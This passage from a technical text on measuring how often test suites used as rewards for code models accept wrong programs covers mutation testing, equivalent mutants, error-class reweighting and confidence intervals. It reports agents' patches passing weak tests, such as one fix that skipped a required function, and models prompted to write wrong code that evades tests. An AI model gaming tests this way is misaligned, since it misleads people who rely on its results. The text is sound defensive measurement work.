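where K is the number of killed mutants, T is the number of tests, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of mutants killed by exactly one test and exactly two tests. In the `largest` example, three tests kill four mutants, two of them with one test and two with two tests. The formula gives 4.67 killable mutants, close to the true number of five.

Estimating the number of killable mutants worked much less well on real software. Kuznetsov and colleagues compared twelve estimators with their hand labels for the ten Java projects. No estimator gave a usable number for every project, and some predicted more killable mutants than there were mutants. The best estimator's confidence interval overlapped the hand-labelled one in only three projects. The estimates also changed when they counted whole test classes instead of individual test methods, although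 the number of killable mutants was the same. By contrast, they report that hand-checking 100 mutants gives an estimate within 2% of the true value.

A likely reason for the failure is that these formulas treat the tests as random samples, while developers write tests for particular purposes. But using randomly generated tests made the errors larger, although it gave more usable estimates.

### A stronger test suite as the judge

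A tester can avoid judging whether a surviving mutant is equivalent by running it on a larger test suite and counting it as wrong only if it fails. Zhang's leakiness measure uses the extended MBPP tests this way.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) builds such labels into its mutants from the start. The benchmark measures how well AI coding agents write test suites for 165 open-source applications, given only a description of what each application should do. To make a mutant, the researchers select one test from the application's reference suite and have another agent change the program so that it fails that test. They drop the mutant if it passes the selected test or fails more than 20% of the unrelated tests. Of the final mutants, 73% fail exactly one reference test.

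None of these mutants is equivalent, so the survival rate needs no correction. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, wrote suites that killed 55.5% of the mutants and accepted 44.5%. The 44.5% is not an estimate for typical wrong programs, because the selection favours mutants that are hard to catch.

This method treats a wrong program as correct if it passes both suites. In the running example, suppose the larger suite includes all the reward tests and kills 12 of the 20 wrong survivors. The tester then counts 364 wrong mutants, of which the reward suite accepts 12, and reports a rate of 3.3% instead of 5.4%. The other 8 wrong programs are excluded along with the 28 equivalent ones.

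This error can be large. In *TestSuiteBench*, the suites written with Claude Opus 5 killed 6,584 of 12,130 mutants, so they accepted 45.7%. Adding the suites from two other agents raised the number killed to only 7,134. A tester who had no reference suite and relied on the three agents' combined tests would have discarded the remaining 4,996 mutants as equivalent. The Claude suites would then seem to accept only 550 of 7,134 wrong programs, or 7.7%. Extra tests can't reliably identify equivalent mutants if they miss the same faults as the suites being evaluated.

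### Kills that don't prove a program wrong

The correction for equivalent mutants assumes that every killed mutant is wrong. A time limit rightly rejects a mutant that loops forever, but a test can also time out because a correct program is slow, or crash because the machine has run out of memory. Kuznetsov and colleagues allowed ten seconds per test and removed the mutants that still timed out. Kushigian and colleagues ignore running time when they decide whether a mutant is equivalent. A developer whose reward includes a time limit may prefer to count slow programs as wrong, but should then apply the same limit to the mutants.

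A random test failure can kill a wrong program that the suite would otherwise accept. If 12 of the 352 kills in the example happened this way, the suite really accepts 32 of 372 wrong programs, or 8.6%. A model that submitted one of those 12 programs again would probably get the reward. To reduce this problem, Egashira and colleagues run each suite three times on the reference program and remove tests whose results change.

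Over-strict tests cause a different error. Consider the task "return the position of the largest number", with this reference solution:

```python
def position(xs):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        if xs[i] > xs[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

If a task asks for the position of the largest number in a list and that number appears twice, either position is correct. The reference solution returns the first, and a mutant with `>=` returns the last. The test `position([4, 4]) == 0` kills this mutant and raises the mutation score, although the mutant is correct. In training, correct programs that return the last position would fail the same test and get no reward. Without such a test, the mutant survives, and a tester who treats every difference from the reference solution as an error counts it as a false acceptance. Rajan's audit of SWE-bench patches, which compared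 their behaviour with that of the project's own fix, could contain the same mistake.

The reference solution may itself be wrong. Suppose a developer uses mutant 3 of `largest`, which starts from zero, as the reference. The correct program is then one of the mutants, and because it passes tests A, B and C, it counts as a false acceptance. If the developer generates more tests by recording the reference's output, one of them may require `largest([-4, -9])` to return 0. That test would kill the correct program and reward the buggy one. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications, tests and mutants all inherit the reference program's bugs. They removed obvious cases by hand, such as tests that expected the program to crash at a particular line of its source code.

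The usual safeguard against bad tests is to discard every test that fails on the reference program, as Egashira and colleagues do. This can make a faulty reference harder to discover. If mutant 3 were the reference, the rule would discard `largest([-4, -9]) == -4`, the correct test that would have exposed the bug.

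## The choice of mutation operators as an assumption about errors

With equivalent mutants removed, the running example has 20 survivors among 372 wrong mutants, which gives a false-acceptance rate of 5.4%. This figure counts every mutant equally, but a code model doesn't make errors in the same proportions as a mutation tool. The model may get conditions wrong much more often than constants, and it may make mistakes that no mutation operator can produce.

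### How code sites set the weights

Suppose the tester sorts the 372 mutants by the kind of code that the operator changed.

| Error class | Wrong mutants | Share of mutants | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 120 | 32.3% | 12 | 10.0% |
| Arithmetic and constants | 180 | 48.4% | 3 | 1.7% |
| Returns and deleted statements | 72 | 19.4% | 5 | 6.9% |
| All | 372 | 100% | 20 | 5.4% |

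The overall rate is a weighted average of the three class rates:

F_mut = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

Here f is the survival rate in a class and w is the share of mutants in that class. Nearly half the mutants change arithmetic or constants, and the tests miss very few of them.

These weights depend on the reference solution and the tool. An operator can make a mutant wherever it applies to the code, so a solution with many numbers produces many mutants with wrong constants. If the tool has two operators for numbers instead of one, it produces about twice as many. Neither the amount of numbers in the solution nor the number of operators measures how often a model gets a number wrong.

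Two correct solutions to the same task can give different estimates for the same tests. The loop version of `largest` produced five wrong mutants, and the three tests accepted one of them, or 20%. The solution `return max(xs)` has little to mutate. Its two mutants would replace `max` with `min` or return nothing, and the tests would reject both, so the estimated rate would be 0%.

Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025), in *LLMorpheus*, ran two mutation tools on the same 13 JavaScript packages, using each package's existing tests. StrykerJS applies fixed operators. LLMorpheus, their own tool, removes a condition, part of a loop header or part of a function call, and prompts a language model for three buggy replacements. StrykerJS produced more mutants than LLMorpheus for Complex.js, which is full of arithmetic (1,302 against 1,199). For q, which relies heavily on method calls, LLMorpheus produced almost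 twice as many as StrykerJS (2,035 against 1,058).

This difference affects the pooled results. Over all 13 packages, 39.4% of StrykerJS's mutants survived, compared with 47.0% of LLMorpheus's. But q has by far the highest survival rate, about 88% with either tool, and it accounts for 21% of StrykerJS's mutants and 30% of LLMorpheus's. If q made up 30% of the mutants for both tools, StrykerJS's pooled rate would be 44.9%, so most of the gap comes from q's larger share of LLMorpheus's mutants.

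Equivalent mutants explain some of the remaining differences. Tip and colleagues checked up to 50 surviving mutants per package by hand and found that about 20% of LLMorpheus's were equivalent, compared with 1% of StrykerJS's. For a package that handles time zones, 13.4% of LLMorpheus's mutants survived and 4.3% of StrykerJS's did. Removing the equivalent mutants lowers LLMorpheus's rate to 6.0% and leaves StrykerJS's unchanged.

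### Reweighting to match the model's errors

If the tester knows how often the model makes each kind of error, those shares can replace the mutants' shares. Suppose 60% of the model's wrong programs have a faulty condition, 10% have faulty arithmetic or a wrong constant, and 30% have a faulty return or a missing statement. Then

estimated F = 0.6 × 12/120 + 0.1 × 3/180 + 0.3 × 5/72 = 8.25%

The tester doesn't have to run anything again. They can count each condition mutant as 1.86 mutants, each arithmetic mutant as 0.21 and each return or deletion mutant as 1.55, just as pollsters give young people's answers more weight when their sample has too few of them.

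The estimate rises from 5.4% to 8.25% because the model tends to make the errors that these tests catch least often. With these three classes, the estimate could never exceed 10%, the highest rate of any class. The higher estimate also relies more heavily on the 120 condition mutants, so its margin of error is wider.

Reweighting corrects the mix of classes but not the mix of errors within a class. Suppose 60 of the 120 condition mutants reverse a comparison, changing `<` to `>=`, and one of these survives. The other 60 move a boundary, changing `<` to `<=`, and 11 survive. If all the model's faulty conditions are boundary errors, the right survival rate for the class is 11 out of 60, or 18.3%, and the estimate becomes 13.25%. Narrower classes reduce this problem but leave fewer mutants for estimating each rate.

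The original weights act as a prior, which in Bayesian statistics is a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. Counting all mutants equally amounts to assuming, before looking at any of the model's programs, that 48% of its errors involve arithmetic or constants. Data normally correct a bad prior, but more mutants can't correct this one, because they show how often the tests miss each kind of error and not how often the model makes it. With a hundred times as many mutants from the same operators and solution, the weight on arithmetic and constants would still be about 48%.

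The model's own errors can update the prior. For example, a tester might treat the mutants' shares as worth 20 observed errors, then examine 50 of the model's wrong programs and find the 60/10/30 split. The updated estimate is

(20 × 5.38% + 50 × 8.25%) ÷ 70 = 7.4%

With 500 wrong programs instead of 50, it would be 8.1%, and the mutants' shares would hardly matter.

### Errors that no operator makes

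Reweighting requires at least some mutants in every class. Suppose a quarter of the model's wrong programs leave out a requirement or use the wrong algorithm, and no operator makes such errors. The other three quarters follow the 60/10/30 split. If f is the unknown rate at which the tests accept programs in the extra class, then

F = 0.75 × 8.25% + 0.25 × f

Since f can be anything from 0% to 100%, F can be anything from 6.2% to 31.2%. The width of this range always equals the share of errors in the extra class, here 25 percentage points, so running more mutants doesn't narrow it.

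The range is narrower if we assume that the tests accept programs with the missing errors at least as often as programs with faulty conditions. Then f is at least 10% and F is at least 8.7%. A better approach is to write some programs with the missing errors and run the tests on them. If the tests accepted a quarter of these programs, the estimate would be 12.4%, provided that the programs resembled the model's own.

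Adding operators also helps, because it moves errors from the extra class into a class with a measured rate. Tip and colleagues describe real bugs that StrykerJS can't reproduce. In one, a package for compressing folders required write access to a folder that it only needed to read. LLMorpheus can introduce similar errors because it can change which function, variable or property the code refers to. In a small test with four real bugs from another collection, LLMorpheus always produced either the bug itself or a mutant that failed the same tests.

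LLMorpheus still changes one fragment of an existing solution rather than writing a new solution with a different algorithm. Its designers chose which fragments are eligible. Its weights also come from the code, because each eligible fragment gets three suggestions whether or not models often make mistakes there.

Ordinary mutation operators can sometimes imitate omissions. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to change the output format of a function called `escape()`, which also required an update to `urlize()`, a function that reverses the formatting. The coding agent Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the tests never ran `urlize()`. A mutation tool could imitate this omission by altering the relevant code in `urlize()`, since the reference solution contains it. But an omitted requirement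 that takes many lines to implement may not correspond to any single change.

### Learning the weights from failed programs

The tester could learn the weights by collecting the programs that failed the tests during training and classifying their errors. For each program, the tester could look for the smallest edit that corrects it and note what kind of code the edit changes. Programs that no small edit can repair would go into the extra class.

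These programs are a biased sample because they exclude the wrong programs that the tests accept. If a class of errors accounts for a share w of all wrong programs and the tests accept a fraction f of that class, the failures from that class make up only w × (1 − f) of all wrong programs. The sample therefore underrepresents the errors that the tests miss most often.

With the three original classes, this hardly matters. The 60/10/30 split becomes 59/11/30 among the failed programs, and the estimate falls from 8.25% to 8.18%. But suppose the tests accept 90% of the programs with omitted requirements or wrong algorithms.

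| Error class | Share of all wrong programs | Accepted by the tests | Share of failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 45% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| Arithmetic and constants | 7.5% | 1.7% | 10.3% |
| Returns and deleted statements | 22.5% | 6.9% | 29.4% |
| Omitted requirements and wrong algorithms | 25% | 90.0% | 3.5% |

The true false-acceptance rate is 28.7%. A tester who takes the weights from the last column would think that the operators cannot produce 3.5% of the errors, and would calculate a range of 7.9% to 11.4%, which looks cautious but is far below the true rate.

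The tester can correct the bias for classes that have mutants by dividing each share by 1 − f and rescaling. This doesn't work for the extra class, because its f is unknown. If the tests accept every program in a class, as they do with `return max(xs[:2])`, the class never appears among the failures.

The tester can avoid the bias by also checking programs that passed, either by hand or with stronger tests. These checks directly reveal the false acceptances on those tasks, so mutants are no longer needed there. The weights would still be useful for similar tasks where nobody has checked the model's programs.

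### PROBE's search for gaps in the tests

Li and colleagues compared ordinary mutation operators with a language model on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their system, PROBE, starts from the project's own fix and changes only the functions the fix touched, or the changed lines themselves if they lie outside any function. It has 32 operators, adapted from three Python mutation tools, and tries each one ten times per task at a randomly chosen suitable place. A language model, GPT-5-mini, also generates ten variants per task. PROBE then removes duplicates, cosmetic changes and variants that a language model classifies as equivalent, and runs the project's tests on the rest.

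| Source of variants | Tasks with at least one survivor | Surviving variants |
|---|---|---|
| 32 operators | 50 (10%) | 209 |
| GPT-5-mini | 380 (76%) | 1,915 |
| Either | 385 (77%) | |

PROBE gave GPT-5-mini the tests and asked for slightly wrong implementations that were likely to pass them, while the mutation operators made their changes without using the tests. The large gap therefore doesn't show that errors written by a language model are naturally harder to catch. The 76% measures how often a search for holes in the tests succeeded, as in Rajan's audit, and the variants aren't a sample of the mistakes a model makes when it tries to solve a task. Repeating the experiment without showing GPT-5-mini the tests would help separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of knowing the tests.

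The survival rate is also unknown for both sources, because Li and colleagues report how many variants they tried to make but not how many remained after filtering. GPT-5-mini made at most 5,000 variants, ten per task, so at least 38% of those that reached the tests survived. The limit of 160,000 attempts barely narrows the operators' rate, because an operator with no suitable place in the code makes no mutant, and one with a single suitable place may make the same mutant ten times. The operators' rate would be 10.5% if 2,000 distinct mutants remained, but only 1.0% if 20,000 did.

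Without these totals, the breakdown by error class is hard to interpret. Changes to conditions and Boolean logic make up 52% of the operators' survivors, and changes to arithmetic and constants make up 32%. The tests may be bad at catching faulty conditions, or the operators may make many of them. In the running example, conditions account for 60% of the survivors but only 32% of the mutants, and both counts are needed to calculate the class's survival rate of 10%. One operator, which replaces a condition with "false", produced 55 of the 209 survivors. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the tests never run many of the branches in the fixes.

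Changes to conditions were also the largest group among GPT-5-mini's survivors, at 54%. Another 17% changed a function or class more broadly, which mutation operators that edit a single place rarely reproduce.

To find out why variants survived, two of the researchers examined a random sample of 77 tasks.

| Gap in the tests | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 55.8% | The fix handles several security settings, but the test tries only one |
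| Part of the fix not run | 19.5% | The test covers a customised method but not the default |
| Weak check of the result | 16.9% | The test compares the contents of the returned pages but not their type |
| Unrealistic surroundings | 7.8% | The test never starts with a database password already set |

This table is useful for improving the tests. It doesn't supply weights for an estimate, because it classifies gaps that a search found in the tests rather than errors that models make.

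PROBE next asked GPT-5-mini to write tests that would expose the survivors. PROBE kept a test only if the project's fix and harmless rewrites of it, such as renaming variables, passed and at least one survivor failed. A language model then removed tests that seemed to depend on details of the fix. This left 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks.

Li and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from ten leading coding agents. Each agent's apparent solve rate fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, or 6.6 on average. The new tests rejected 329 patches that had passed the original ones. The researchers examined 66 of these and concluded that they were wrong, although they also mention one ambiguous case. Two repeats of the procedure rejected 312 and 353 patches.

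These patches are better evidence about models' errors than the variants are, because the agents wrote them while trying to solve the tasks. They also allow a rough estimate of the false-acceptance rate. TRAE, the agent with the largest fall, passed the original tests on 376 tasks and failed on 124. The new tests rejected 45 of the 376 passing patches, so at least 12.0% of them were wrong. If all 124 failing patches were also wrong, TRAE wrote at least 169 wrong patches and the original tests accepted at least 45 of them, a pooled false-acceptance rate of at least 26.6%. For the two agents with the smallest fall, the corresponding minimums are 5.3% and 16.8%. All four figures are minimums because the new tests cover fewer than half the tasks and may miss errors even in those.

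Tests based on GPT-5-mini's variants rejected 317 of the 329 patches. Only tests based on the operators' survivors caught the other 12. So the search found many gaps that had let agents' patches pass, although it couldn't measure how often this happens.

A rival method, UTBoost, rejected 129 patches from the same agents, and only 14 of these were among PROBE's 329. This small overlap is more plausibly explained by the methods finding different kinds of error than by a very large number of wrong patches. The capture-recapture formula used to count fish would give an estimate of about 3,000 wrong patches (329 × 129 ÷ 14) among the 3,851 that originally passed, but it assumes that each method is equally likely to detect a wrong patch whether or not the other detects it.

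### Mutants chosen because they are hard to catch

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, based their mutants on errors that language models commonly make in software tasks. They grouped these errors into five strategies:

- breaking the rules for how other code calls a function;
- changing boundaries and conditions;
- mishandling types and data formats;
- corrupting stored data or relying on the order of calls;
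- departing from the exact behaviour that a test expects.

One example is a function that should only check a user's data but also deletes a field from it. Later code that needs the field may then behave incorrectly. Most standard mutation operators can't introduce this kind of error.

An AI agent used these strategies to plant 2,636 errors in the reference solutions of 800 tasks. The table compares the agent's mutants on the 500 Python tasks with two simpler kinds. Seven language models wrote test suites, and the table shows how many mutants of each kind those suites killed.

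| Mutants | Average killed | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators | 71.0% | 55.6% to 75.4% |
| Language model with examples of the strategies | 55.0% | 35.3% to 69.5% |
| Agent, with selection | 39.8% | 25.6% to 63.7% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the low figure for the agent's mutants to greater realism, but they also selected these mutants for difficulty. They ran ten model-written test suites against each candidate and kept the top half of those that got past more than three suites. This would lower the share killed even if the mutants looked nothing like real errors. The mutants in the middle row, which didn't go through this selection, account for about half of the fall from 71.0% to 39.8%.

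The strategies describe what kinds of errors models make, but they don't give those kinds realistic weights. The number of mutants of each kind depends on what the agent planted and what survived the selection. Some of the errors are also debatable. One strategy rewords an error message without changing its meaning, which is wrong only if the task requires the exact words.

The results show that no fixed factor can convert one kind of survival rate into another. Test suites from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder accepted similar shares of the fixed-operator mutants (24.6% and 27.8%), but very different shares of the agent's mutants (36.3% and 66.7%). A developer who doubled every operator-based estimate to allow for harder errors would overestimate the survival rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests and underestimate it for Qwen3-Coder's.

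*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used both random mutants and purposely designed wrong programs to check formal specifications instead of tests. A formal specification describes mathematically what a program must do, and software called a verifier tries to prove that the program does it for every allowed input. A weak specification, like a weak test suite, accepts wrong programs.

The verifier accepted 211 of 25,457 mutants with a single change, for a reported rejection rate of 99.2%. Ma and colleagues required a score of only 80% for each specification, because some mutants change values that the specification deliberately leaves open. The check didn't apply to 116 specifications, because their reference programs contained nothing that the operators could change.

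Ma and colleagues consider the designed programs a stricter check. Language models tried to write wrong programs that the specification would accept. Whenever a model succeeded, the researchers revised the specification and added the program to a permanent collection. The collection has 15,628 wrong programs, including the original bugs and near misses, and the final specifications reject all of them.

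Neither result estimates a false-acceptance rate for a model's errors. The 99.2% depends on how the operators weight different errors, and the score on the designed programs is perfect because the specifications were revised until they rejected every one. The 99.2% also describes the specifications after these revisions, so we don't know how well they scored against mutants when they still accepted some of the designed programs.

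Mutants also can't reveal that a specification omits a function, because they change only the functions it covers. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications for the 500 tasks, an average of 42.5% of them left out part of the required behaviour, mostly by covering too few functions. A specification that omits a function can reject every mutant of the functions it covers and still allow any behaviour in the one it omits.

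## Sampling error and confidence intervals

If the tester drew another 400 mutants from the same reference solution, the number of wrong survivors would probably not be 20 again. A confidence interval shows how much the estimate could vary because of this random draw alone. The method for computing a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

The "true rate" depends on what the tester wants to measure. If it is the false-acceptance rate for all the mutants that the tool can make from this solution, the tester can run them all and eliminate sampling error. But if it is the rate for a wider population, such as the errors that the same operators could introduce into any correct solution to the task, even the complete set of mutants from one solution is only a sample.

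*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026), a study of rewards for models that write database queries, reports two kinds of confidence interval for the same training results. The first, computed by resampling the test questions, shows how much the result depends on which questions the test included. The second treats three training runs as the sample and shows how much the result might change if someone trained the model again. Because there are only three runs, the second interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, instead of the usual 1.96.

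### Random draws from a fixed set

Suppose first that the target is the fixed set of wrong mutants, and that a fraction F of them survive. Draw one at random and let X be 1 if it survives and 0 if the suite kills it. The average of X is F. Because X² equals X, the average of X² is also F, so the variance of X is F − F², or F(1 − F). For n independent draws, the variance of the estimated rate is

F(1 − F) ÷ n

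The draws are not quite independent, because a tester doesn't run the same mutant twice. Each survivor drawn leaves fewer to find. Let c be the covariance between any two draws. The variance of the number of survivors is then nF(1 − F) + n(n − 1)c. If the tester draws all N wrong mutants, that number never changes and its variance is zero, so c must be −F(1 − F) ÷ (N − 1). Substituting this gives the variance of the estimated rate:

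F(1 − F) ÷ n × (N − n) ÷ (N − 1)

The second factor is the finite-population correction. It makes the interval 5% narrower if the 372 wrong mutants are a tenth of all the wrong mutants, and 29% narrower if they are half. If the 372 are all the wrong mutants, the width is zero. The calculations below omit the correction because the running example assumes that the tool can make far more mutants than the tester draws.

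### Three intervals for 20 survivors out of 372

The simplest interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors, where p is the observed rate and the standard error is calculated from p. For 20 survivors out of 372, the standard error is 1.17 percentage points and the interval is 3.1% to 7.7%. This method works badly for low rates. With no survivors, the standard error is zero, which implies certainty that the suite accepts no wrong programs.

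The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate F for which p lies within 1.96 standard errors of F. Solving for the two ends gives, with z = 1.96,

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the running example, the result is 3.5% to 8.2%. The interval extends further above the estimate of 5.4% than below it.

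The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the rate at which 20 or more survivors would turn up 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 20 or fewer would. That gives 3.3% to 8.2%. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so they are usually a little wider than necessary.

All three intervals assume that the tester has labelled every survivor correctly. In the earlier example with 25 undecided survivors, the estimate ranged from 15 out of 367 to 40 out of 392. The lower Wilson limit of the first and the upper limit of the second give an interval of 2.5% to 13.6%, and much of its width comes from the missing labels.

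### The reweighted estimate

Reweighting the three error classes to match the model's mistakes raised the estimate to 8.25%. Each class has its own sampling error, and the variances add up after multiplying each by the square of its weight:

variance = w₁²f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + w₂²f₂(1 − f₂)/n₂ + w₃²f₃(1 − f₃)/n₃

The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 1.88 percentage points and a 95% normal-approximation interval of 4.6% to 11.9%. Faulty conditions contribute 77% of the variance, because they make up 60% of the model's errors but only 120 of the 372 mutants. The estimate is about as precise as one from 215 mutants drawn in the same proportions as the model's errors.

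A tester who knows the class weights in advance can reduce the margin of error by sampling mutants in those proportions. With about 223 condition mutants, 37 arithmetic mutants and 112 returns or deletions, the same total would give a margin of ±2.8 points instead of ±3.7. The theoretically optimal split, which also accounts for the variability of each class, would only reduce the margin to ±2.7.

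None of these intervals accounts for a wrong choice of operators. The range from 4.6% to 11.9% depends on the assumptions that the 60/10/30 weights are exact and that the model makes no other kinds of error. Using a hundred times as many mutants would shrink the interval to a tenth of its width, but it could still be centered on the wrong value.

### How many mutants are enough

Gopinath and colleagues asked whether large programs need large samples of mutants. They derived a sample size from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its average. To keep the error in the mutation score below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

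n ≥ 1 ÷ (4ε²δ)

This formula assumes the least favourable score, 50%. With 1,000 mutants and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is about ±7 points. Treating the score as normally distributed, which is a good approximation for samples this large, reduces the margin to ±3.1 points. Neither margin depends on the size of the program.

They checked this on Apache commons-math, a Java library with about 95,000 lines of code. The tool made 122,484 mutants, and the library's tests killed 74.03% of them. They then drew 1,000 mutants at random, calculated the sample's score, and repeated this 100,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores ran from 71.3% to 76.7%.

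They then sampled mutants from 158 open-source Java projects. With 100 mutants, 95% of the estimates were off by no more than about 7.2 points. With 1,000 mutants, 95% were between 2.1 points too low and 1.5 points too high, and the average error was 0.62 points.

These errors are smaller than the theoretical limits, which Gopinath and colleagues attribute partly to similarity between mutants. They argue that similar mutants have positively correlated outcomes, so a smaller sample is enough. In their example, ten mutants are identical, so testing one gives the result for all ten.

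The argument is backwards, because positive covariance increases the variance of a total, as the paper's variance formula shows, and a larger variance requires a larger sample. The paper's sample sizes don't depend on this argument. When a tester draws at random from a fixed set, the variance depends only on the share of mutants that survive, the sample size and the size of the set. Suppose 1,000 mutants form 100 groups of ten identical copies, and 10 of the groups survive. A randomly drawn mutant then survives with probability 10%, the same as if all 1,000 were different and 100 survived. The ten-copies example works only because the tester already knows that the mutants are copies.

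Similarity is also not needed to explain their results. For commons-math, the binomial formula with the true score of 74.03% gives a range of 71.3% to 76.7%, the same as the observed range. The ±3.1-point limit was wider only because it was calculated with a score of 50% instead of 74%. The ±7-point limit is much wider mainly because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. Even with the true score, the inequality would give about ±6.2 points.

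Scores far from 50% also explain the small errors for the 158 projects, whose scores averaged 31.1% with a standard deviation of 27.5 points. Averaging the binomial variance over scores with that mean and spread gives an expected margin of about ±7.3 points for samples of 100, close to the observed 7.2. For samples of 1,000 it gives ±2.3 points, slightly more than observed. The observed margin may be smaller because projects needed only 1,000 mutants to qualify, and a sample of 1,000 has almost no sampling error when a project has few more mutants than that.

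### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A tester can also draw mutants one at a time and stop once the interval is narrow enough. Sahinoglu and Spafford (1990) applied this kind of sequential method to mutation testing in *Sequential Statistical Procedures for Approving Test Sets Using Mutation-Based Software Testing*. Cornejo, Pastore and Briand (2021), in *Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used it on satellite software, where running every mutant of one component would have taken about 11,000 hours. They recalculated the exact interval after each mutant and stopped when it was less than 10 points wide. This took between 248 and 366 mutants across five programs, and 95% of the estimates were within 5 points of the true score.

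Those programs had mutation scores between 65% and 82%. A 10-point interval is much less useful for a suite that accepts few wrong programs. Five survivors among 100 mutants would satisfy the rule, but the interval would run from 1.6% to 11.3%, so its upper end would be seven times its lower end. The tester could also stop, with an estimate of zero, if the suite killed all of the first 36 wrong mutants. If the true false-acceptance rate were 5.4%, this would happen about 14% of the time. Estimating a rate near 5.4% to within one point takes about 1,950 wrong mutants.

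Cornejo and colleagues also measured the correlation between the outcomes of different draws, to check whether it made their intervals too narrow. For samples of 300, their estimates for the five programs ranged from −0.0004 to just above zero. Random draws from a fixed set are nearly uncorrelated even if the set contains many near-copies, so these estimates don't show that the mutants were dissimilar. Drawing without replacement makes the correlation slightly negative.

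### Mutants on the same line

Similarity between mutants matters if the tester wants an estimate for a wider population of errors. Tests often catch all the mutants on a line or miss them all, for instance when no test runs that line. If the tester treats the lines of one reference solution as a sample of the lines that correct solutions might contain, 12 mutants on one line provide less information than 12 mutants on 12 different lines.

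*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study of software at Google, gives some evidence of this clustering. The researchers made nearly 400,000 mutants of lines that programmers had changed while fixing 1,502 bugs. On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. That figure doesn't translate directly into a correlation, because if 5% of mutants survived independently, two mutants on the same line would both survive or both be killed 90.5% of the time. Such agreement would be much stronger evidence on lines with many mutants.

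Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two mutants on the same line, and suppose that each line has b mutants. Each mutant then has a covariance of ρF(1 − F) with each of the b − 1 others on its line. Adding these terms multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the design effect:

1 + (b − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of mutants by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent mutants that would be equally informative. Suppose the 372 wrong mutants lie on 31 lines, with 12 on each. For a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 4.3 and the effective sample size is about 87.

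| Correlation within a line | Effective sample size | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 372 | 3.5% to 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 177 | 2.9% to 9.7% |
| 0.3 | 87 | 2.3% to 12.3% |
| 0.5 | 57 | 1.9% to 14.5% |

The estimate is 5.4% in every row. Running more mutants on the same 31 lines would barely narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 31 ÷ 0.3, or about 103, however many mutants each line has. The tester needs more lines, which usually means more reference solutions. Even these wider intervals are valid only if the lines are a fair sample, and a single solution may well be unusual.

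Clustering also matters for a fixed set of mutants if the tester draws whole lines at random and runs every mutant on each line. The sampling unit is then the line rather than the mutant, so the design effect applies.

Zhang's training study shows how much clustering by task can widen a confidence interval. An audit of 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests confirmed 1,342 (47.6%) as wrong. Treating each program as independent would give an interval of about 45.7% to 49.4%, but Zhang resampled whole tasks and got 36.4% to 60.5%. A sample of about 66 independent programs would give an interval that wide.

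### Sampling every operator or every line

The intuition about identical mutants is useful in stratified sampling, where the tester divides the mutants into groups, called strata, and draws some from each. Every sample then contains the same share of each stratum, so the sampling error comes only from differences between mutants in the same stratum.

Stratifying by operator gains little if the suite kills most mutants of every kind. In the running example, drawing the three error classes in proportion to their numbers would reduce the variance by only about 3%. Stratifying by line helps more. If the correlation within lines is 0.3, taking mutants from every line removes roughly 30% of the variance and makes the interval 16% narrower. If the suite killed either all or none of the mutants on each line, testing one per line would be enough. The tester would still have to weight each result by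 the number of wrong mutants on its line, because otherwise a line with two mutants would count as much as a line with twenty.

Stratified sampling has brought only small gains in practice. Gopinath and colleagues compared simple random sampling with sampling stratified by operator, line and combinations of the two, drawing between 1/64 and 1/2 of each project's mutants. With every method, errors above one point occurred only in samples of fewer than 1,000 mutants. Cornejo and colleagues compared random sampling with drawing the same percentage of mutants from every function, and both methods needed about 9% of the mutants to be accurate on all five programs.

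Stratified sampling also lets a tester sample a rare group more heavily, as long as the final estimate weights each group by its true share. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) did this when checking test inputs that an automatic audit had rejected. People examined 300 of these inputs, drawn from groups produced by different methods. The weighted share that both judges called invalid was 94.4%, with an interval of 91.9% to 96.5%. This overall rate hides differences between groups, since the share was only 66.2% in one group of 50 inputs.

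### When no mutant survives

If a suite kills every wrong mutant in a sample, the estimated false-acceptance rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A suite with a false-acceptance rate F kills n randomly drawn wrong mutants in a row with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the suite had killed all 372 wrong mutants, the one-sided upper limit would be 0.8%. The upper end of a two-sided exact interval would be about 1%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

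To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 kills in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Gopinath and colleagues cite earlier work for the figure of 299 but with 99% confidence, which would take 459 kills. If one mutant survives, the tester needs 473 wrong mutants in total to reach the same conclusion with 95% confidence.

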